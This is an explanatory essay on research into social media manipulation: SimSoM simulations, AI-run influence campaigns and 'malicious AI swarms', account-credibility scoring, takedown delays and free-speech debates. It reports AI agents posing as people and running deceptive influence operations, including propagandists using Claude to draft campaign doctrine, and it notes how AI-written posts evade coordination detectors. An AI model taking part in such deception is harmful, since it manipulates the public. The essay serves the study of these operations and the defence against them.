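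Fox8 shows that AI makes deception and flooding easier. A language model can write many versions of a post for different readers, which could raise appeal and so φ, and software can share posts as often as a platform allows, which raises θ. One operator can also run more accounts, which in SimSoM is equivalent to raising γ. But the biggest losses in the simulations require many real followers, and posts that are easy to write don't guarantee a following. The main question is therefore whether AI-run accounts can persuade many more people to follow them.

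In 2026, Menczer co-wrote an article in *Science* on "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI agents that work together to influence people. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) summarises its argument. Older botnets mostly repeated slogans, whereas a swarm could hold long conversations, remember earlier ones, answer criticism and build credibility over time. Its agents could join a community, identify the influential members and make an opinion look widely shared. In SimSoM, these abilities would correspond to higher levels of both infiltration and deception.

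Swarms would also talk to people, change tactics and learn from what works, which SimSoM's fake accounts cannot do. Every message those accounts post has a quality of zero, whereas a patient campaign might post mostly good material for months and lie only when it mattered. According to The Record, Meta's David Agranovich told reporters that such operations often try to build credibility and relationships before they introduce their messaging. In SimSoM, each good post from such an account would raise the average quality of feeds, so the more dangerous campaign could appear less harmful in the model.

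### AI-run campaigns in 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it now finds AI-generated content in virtually every influence network it disrupts, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). One Iran-linked network it removed had 35 accounts, some posing as American students, activists and designers. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram meme pages. Meta called the network's reach moderate and its engagement "meaningful but limited". The Record reported that another Iranian network had about 41,000 Instagram followers but received minimal engagement from real users.

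These campaigns are small by SimSoM's standards. Even if all 79,400 followers were real Americans, they would be less than 0.1 per cent of Instagram's users in the United States, who number well over 100 million. In SimSoM, about 5 per cent of users follow at least one fake account at the lowest infiltration that Truong and colleagues tested. The campaign might still have reached a much larger share of a smaller community.

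Using AI to make memes is also very different from letting it run a campaign. Schroeder and colleagues distinguish four levels of AI involvement. At the first, people use AI to write or translate posts. At the second, people still largely direct networks of distinct fake personas. At the third, AI agents adjust messages and targets in response to engagement and coordinate with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper treats as speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and divide tasks among themselves. Writing in October 2026, they found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. They expect mixed campaigns to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to accounts while AI supplies volume.

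Meta reached a similar conclusion in August. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which mainly covers the first half of the year, says that Meta had not yet seen threat actors make extensive use, at scale, of agentic AI, which can plan and carry out tasks by itself. It says that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevented full automation. Meta can see account data that outside researchers cannot, but it also has an interest in showing that its defences work.

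In September, *The New York Times* published an investigation that seems to show the opposite. According to the Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), a report from the Anadolu news agency, the Times found that the campaigns built autonomous agents from freely available Chinese AI models. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* adds that groups in Israel did the same, and that the campaigns together released thousands of autonomous bots on social media.

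The investigation doesn't necessarily contradict Schroeder and colleagues. An agent can post and reply without supervision while people still choose the campaign's goals, and thousands of such agents would be a fully autonomous swarm only if they also adapted and organised their work together. But the investigation does make it hard to treat autonomous accounts as a purely future threat. Most likely, some campaigns had begun to hand routine work to AI agents by September 2026, while people kept control of the strategy.

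Evidence that AI-assisted influence campaigns change minds is still missing. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes Iranian state propagandists using Anthropic's AI model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. It concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question. Even counting the bots would not show how much they damaged people's feeds, since that also depends on how many real users saw their posts.

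## The policies the authors drew from the models

If the harm depends on how many real users follow fake accounts, stopping those accounts from gaining followers should reduce it. Truong and colleagues put this first among their recommendations in 2024. Each recommendation responds to something in their simulations of attacks, but they did not simulate any of the defences.

| Proposal | Result behind it |
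|---|---|
| Detect and remove deceptive accounts | Infiltration did the most damage within the ranges tested |
| Make accounts that post at very high rates prove they are human | Flooding crowded good messages out of feeds |
| Warn users about the accounts they follow | Inauthentic accounts do harm only through their followers |
| Teach all users about manipulation, not only influential ones | Random following did more damage than targeting hubs |

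### How well the simulations support each proposal

Removing inauthentic accounts is the policy closest to what the simulations tested. In the model, having fewer of these accounts has the same effect as giving them fewer followers, so removing nine in ten should work like cutting γ from 0.1 to 0.01. With flooding and deception at full strength, that would raise relative quality from 30 per cent to just under 70 per cent. But this compares two networks that each have a fixed set of inauthentic accounts, and it leaves out how long a platform takes to find them, how many real users it deletes by mistake and how soon the operator opens new accounts.

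For flooding, Lou and colleagues noted in their 2020 draft that Twitter let an account post 2,400 messages a day, or one every 36 seconds. A check on such accounts would be hard to get around in SimSoM. If 64 accounts each share a message once, its engagement reaches 64 only in the feed of someone who follows all of them, and at γ = 0.01 a typical user follows five. On a real platform, however, supersharers who retweet by hand would pass the check.

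Truong and colleagues also cite Matthew Jackson, Suraj Malladi and David McAdams, who found that limiting how far or how widely messages travel can reduce the share of distorted ones. The models by Jackson's group treat distortion as random error, not as the work of an adversary.

The proposed warnings would appear when a user follows an account that posts low-quality content, or when an account the user already follows is suspended, changes its name, or posts and deletes a lot of material. Lou and colleagues wanted a warning before users follow any account without a strong record of human-like activity. Either kind would lower γ, the probability that a user follows a given fake account, if people heeded it, but neither version of the model includes warnings.

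The case for teaching everyone depends on the targeting result, so it applies only to very large campaigns. Where a small fringe sees most of the junk, as on Twitter in 2016, general lessons would mostly reach people who rarely see it. The simplest lesson is a reminder to think about accuracy. Truong and colleagues cite experiments in which reminders improved what people posted and reshared, and evidence that flooding weakens the effect. The model's simulated users can't see a message's quality, so under the current rules a reminder couldn't change their choices. The researchers suggest a future version of the model in which users who have seen a warning become less likely to reshare low-quality messages.

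### Later proposals

Menczer presented the recommendations to general readers in an essay on foreign influence operations, which The Conversation published on 8 October 2024, four weeks before the US presidential election. He wanted platforms to moderate more and to make it harder to open fake accounts and post automatically. Because anyone can build tools from open-source AI models, he argued that regulation should target the spread of AI content instead of its production. For example, a platform could require a creator to prove a post's accuracy or provenance before large numbers of people see it.

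That last idea goes well beyond anything in the simulations. A witness with a phone can often show where a video came from, but proving that a claim is accurate can take weeks, and the rule would delay true reports along with false ones.

In *Swarms of AI bots can sway people’s beliefs* (February 2026), Menczer asked first for regulation that gives researchers access to platform data. He also called for AI companies and platforms to watermark and label AI-generated content, and for limits on the money accounts can earn from fake engagement.

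The swarms article in *Science* has the longest list. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, don't expect to prevent manipulation completely and aim to make it more expensive and easier to discover. Their main proposals are:

- Platforms would run detectors continuously, under public audit, and look for unusual coordination instead of judging whether posts are true.
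- Users could switch on "AI shields" that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm.
- Stronger identity checks, such as cryptographic proofs, would let people verify themselves and still post anonymously.
- A network of universities and other organisations, the "AI Influence Observatory", would collect evidence and publish incident reports.
- Platforms would discount fake engagement when they rank posts and share revenue. App stores and advertising markets could drop platforms that don't comply.

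They also suggest that defenders could use labelled AI agents to answer manipulation, but call this perhaps the most dangerous measure, since a government could use such agents against its critics. They cite SimSoM in describing how agents can win followers in vulnerable communities, but the model does not test any of their defences. They expect attackers to adapt, for instance by training swarms to imitate real grassroots movements.

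### Finding low-credibility accounts

A platform that warns people about whom they follow needs to know which accounts spread bad information. In *Account credibility inference based on news-sharing networks*, Truong, Allen and Menczer (2022) compared ways to estimate this from whom an account reshares and which news sources it links to. Their paper, finalized in 2024, uses real posts and does not simulate fake accounts.

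One of their methods, LoCred, passes suspicion along chains of reshares:

1. Count how often each account i has reshared each account j, and call this number Gⱼᵢ.
2. Give every account on a list L of known low-credibility accounts a starting score s⁰ of 1/|L|, where |L| is the length of the list. Everyone else starts at 0.
3. Update every account's score with the formula

   sᵢ ← (1 − α)·Σⱼ (Gⱼᵢ / Σₗ Gⱼₗ)·sⱼ + α·sᵢ⁰, with α = 0.85

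   where the fraction is i's share of all the reshares that j received.
4. Repeat step 3 until the scores settle. Higher scores mean lower credibility.

Suppose Dan is the only account on the list. Ann has reshared him eight times and Ben twice, and Dan reshares nobody. Dan's score settles at 0.85. Ann's is 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.85, or 0.102, and Ben's is about 0.026. If Cat is the only person who reshares Ann, Cat gets 0.15 × 0.102, or about 0.015, although she has never reshared Dan.

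Ann's score would be the same if she had also reshared a thousand posts from reliable accounts, because the formula divides by the reshares Dan received, not by Ann's own activity. LoCred can therefore give a bad score to someone who mostly shares good content. The second method, CoCred, takes more account of a user's overall habits. It scores an account largely by averaging the scores of the news sources it links to, and scores a source by averaging the scores of the accounts that link to it. It repeats these two steps but keeps the labels of known accounts fixed, apart from rescaling.

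The researchers tested the methods on tweets about COVID-19 from March 2020, and on Twitter and Facebook posts about the 2022 US midterm elections. They labelled an account low-credibility if its sources averaged below 60 out of 100 in NewsGuard's ratings. Then they hid the labels of a fifth of the known accounts, tried to recover them, and repeated this for each fifth. The table shows the chance that a method ranks a random low-credibility account as less credible than a random high-credibility one (the area under the ROC curve), so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

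| Method | Twitter, COVID-19 | Twitter, midterms | Facebook, midterms |
|---|---|---|---|
| node2vec on reshares | 0.910 | 0.885 | no reshare data |
| LoCred | 0.768 | 0.773 | no reshare data |
| CoCred | 0.802 | 0.831 | 0.715 |
| node2vec on shared sources | 0.654 | 0.873 | 0.829 |
| PageRank Trust | 0.516 | 0.520 | no reshare data |

The best method, node2vec, turns each account's position in the network into a list of 128 numbers, and a classifier checks the labels of the ten most similar accounts. It works because unreliable accounts tend to reshare one another. PageRank Trust treats each reshare as a sign of trust and does hardly better than chance, which suggests that popularity on Twitter is poor evidence of reliability.

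These scores may not hold for accounts that link to unrated sites, which are the accounts a platform most needs help with. The researchers tested only accounts whose sources NewsGuard had rated in full, and a platform with those ratings could average them instead of using the methods. Truong and colleagues add that the methods miss false claims in posts without links, and that an account's score can change with the topic. Someone who is normally careful may share unconfirmed sources when information is scarce, as it was early in the pandemic.

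A low-credibility account may also belong to a real person who trusts a bad website, because the methods find likely spreaders of misinformation "regardless of intention". A fake account can score well if it links to respected newspapers until the week of an election. The scores are therefore better suited to warnings or lower ranking than to deleting accounts.

Menczer's group looks for fake accounts by checking for coordination, such as accounts that post in sync, amplify the same users or share identical sets of links and images. AI-written posts are more varied and harder to catch this way. But Menczer argues that agents with a common goal still show unusual patterns in their timing, their movement through the network and the stories they promote.

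### How fast platforms remove illegal posts

Menczer's group has since used SimSoM to simulate removal as a countermeasure against illegal posts by ordinary users, rather than against fake accounts. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) draws on a public database set up under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, where platforms record what they removed and why. The researchers took the 2024 records that explicitly gave illegality as the reason and measured the time from posting to removal. They left out X because its data looked suspicious.

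They then fitted a curve in which the fraction of illegal posts still online after time t is

P(t) = e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the mean delay. The last column of the table follows from this formula.

| Platform | Records | Mean delay τ | Still online after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 31% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 80% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 92% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 95% |
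| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 98% |

The fitted curves understate the longest delays, so the true means are probably longer. The YouTube figure mostly describes copyright, which accounts for 92 per cent of YouTube's records. For hate speech, YouTube's mean delay was 12 days, close to TikTok's 10.

In the simulation, about 1% of messages were illegal. At each time step, an illegal message survived with probability e^(−1/τ), where τ is measured in steps, and otherwise disappeared from every feed. The researchers ran each setting 70 times and compared the results with 70 runs without removal. They measured prevalence (the share of feed positions that illegal messages occupied), reach (how many people saw at least one) and impressions (how many times people saw them).

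Mean delays below about nine hours reduced all three measures by 95 to 100 per cent. With a mean delay of one day, reach and impressions fell by only about 60 per cent. Beyond 46 days, removal had almost no effect. TikTok's and Facebook's delays fall between nine hours and 46 days, while those of Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube are longer than 46 days.

Late removal fails in SimSoM because newer messages have usually pushed the post out of feeds by then. This is plausible for Twitter but much less so for YouTube, where people can keep finding a video for years through search and recommendations. SimSoM doesn't model either of these. The 46-day limit shouldn't be applied to fake accounts, because deleting an account also stops its future posts and so can help even after its old ones have stopped spreading.

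The researchers do not conclude that the law should impose strict deadlines. Judging whether a post is illegal can take careful work, and the answer differs between countries. A platform that faces fines for being slow has a reason to delete legal posts. France's Constitutional Council struck down the Loi Avia, which set tight deadlines, because platforms would have had to decide whether posts were illegal before a judge could.

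A removal deadline usually starts when someone reports a post, and platforms already act fairly quickly after that. Their 2024 transparency reports mostly give a median response below 24 hours. Much of the delay therefore seems to come before anyone reports or detects the post, and a deadline would not shorten it. The researchers recommend immediate removal only in obvious cases. In doubtful ones, a platform could show the post to fewer people while it checks. They also want platforms to publish when they detected each post, so that outsiders can see where the delay occurs.

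### Rules and practice in 2026

The DSA follows a similar approach. Earlier laws in Germany and Austria gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and seven days to remove other illegal content. The DSA sets no fixed deadline, but requires platforms to remove illegal content "expeditiously" once they know about it and to handle reports "in a timely manner".

Most disinformation is legal, so these duties cover little of what SimSoM's inauthentic accounts represent. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA are more relevant because they require the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate, including those from inauthentic or automated use of their services, and to take reasonable steps against those risks. Neither article requires platforms to make fast-posting accounts prove they are human. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data, which is close to what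 Menczer wants from regulators.

Large platforms, including Meta, still remove fake accounts in bulk. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, mention that X took down a network of 200,000 accounts. These totals don't show how many real followers the accounts had or how many similar accounts remain. Menczer thinks the general trend is in the wrong direction. He writes that platforms have relaxed or dropped moderation and pay for engaging content whether or not it is real, and that the US government has dismantled programmes against foreign influence campaigns and cut funding for research on them.

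### Free speech and the charge of censorship

Truong and colleagues end the discussion in their 2024 paper with a brief argument against unlimited free-speech rights for inauthentic accounts. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. People can read only a small part of what others post.
2. Someone who controls many inauthentic accounts can fill people's feeds and push out what real users write.
3. This suppresses human speech.
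4. The right to free speech exists to protect human speech.
5. An unlimited right for these accounts, or for whoever controls them, would therefore defeat its own purpose.

The simulations illustrate the second step, though how often it happens on real platforms is uncertain. The third step is the most doubtful, because celebrities and newspapers also push other people's posts out of feeds, and few would call that suppression. Fake accounts differ because they deceive users by making one operator look like hundreds of independent people. An argument based on deception would be stronger than one based on crowding out, and it would not apply to speakers who are merely popular.

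In his 2024 essay, Menczer adds that the right of free speech "is not a right of exposure", so a platform may limit how widely a post spreads without silencing its author. But by that reasoning, real users lose no right when fake accounts crowd out their posts. Menczer could answer that readers no longer see what other people really think. That is a good reason to act against fake accounts, but it is based on readers' interests rather than speakers' rights.

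Few people believe that any speaker has unlimited rights, and the argument does not settle which limits are fair. In the United States, the First Amendment restricts the government, not private platforms, so the question matters most for laws. Lou and colleagues cited a California law that requires bots to disclose that they are bots when they promote a political candidate. When they wrote, the courts had not yet decided whether bots have First Amendment rights.

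Critics have called both the suspension of abusive accounts and research on detecting bots censorship. The charge against research is weak, since studying an account does not remove it. But the 2025–2026 *Annual Report* of OSoMe, Menczer's own observatory, says that researchers are sometimes targeted for their work.

The accusation against platforms deserves more weight, because detectors make mistakes and most accounts are real. If 500 of 10,000 accounts are fake, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of real users would flag 450 fake accounts and 950 real ones. About two in three flagged accounts would then belong to real people. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of real users, that share would fall to about one in six.

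Identity checks would reduce these mistakes, but Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online lack identification, that criminals can hijack verified accounts, and that real-name rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They want platforms to disclose account flags promptly and have a process for correcting false positives. The harm from an error also depends on the penalty. A real user who has to prove they are human loses a few minutes, but one whose account the platform deletes may lose years of posts and every follower.
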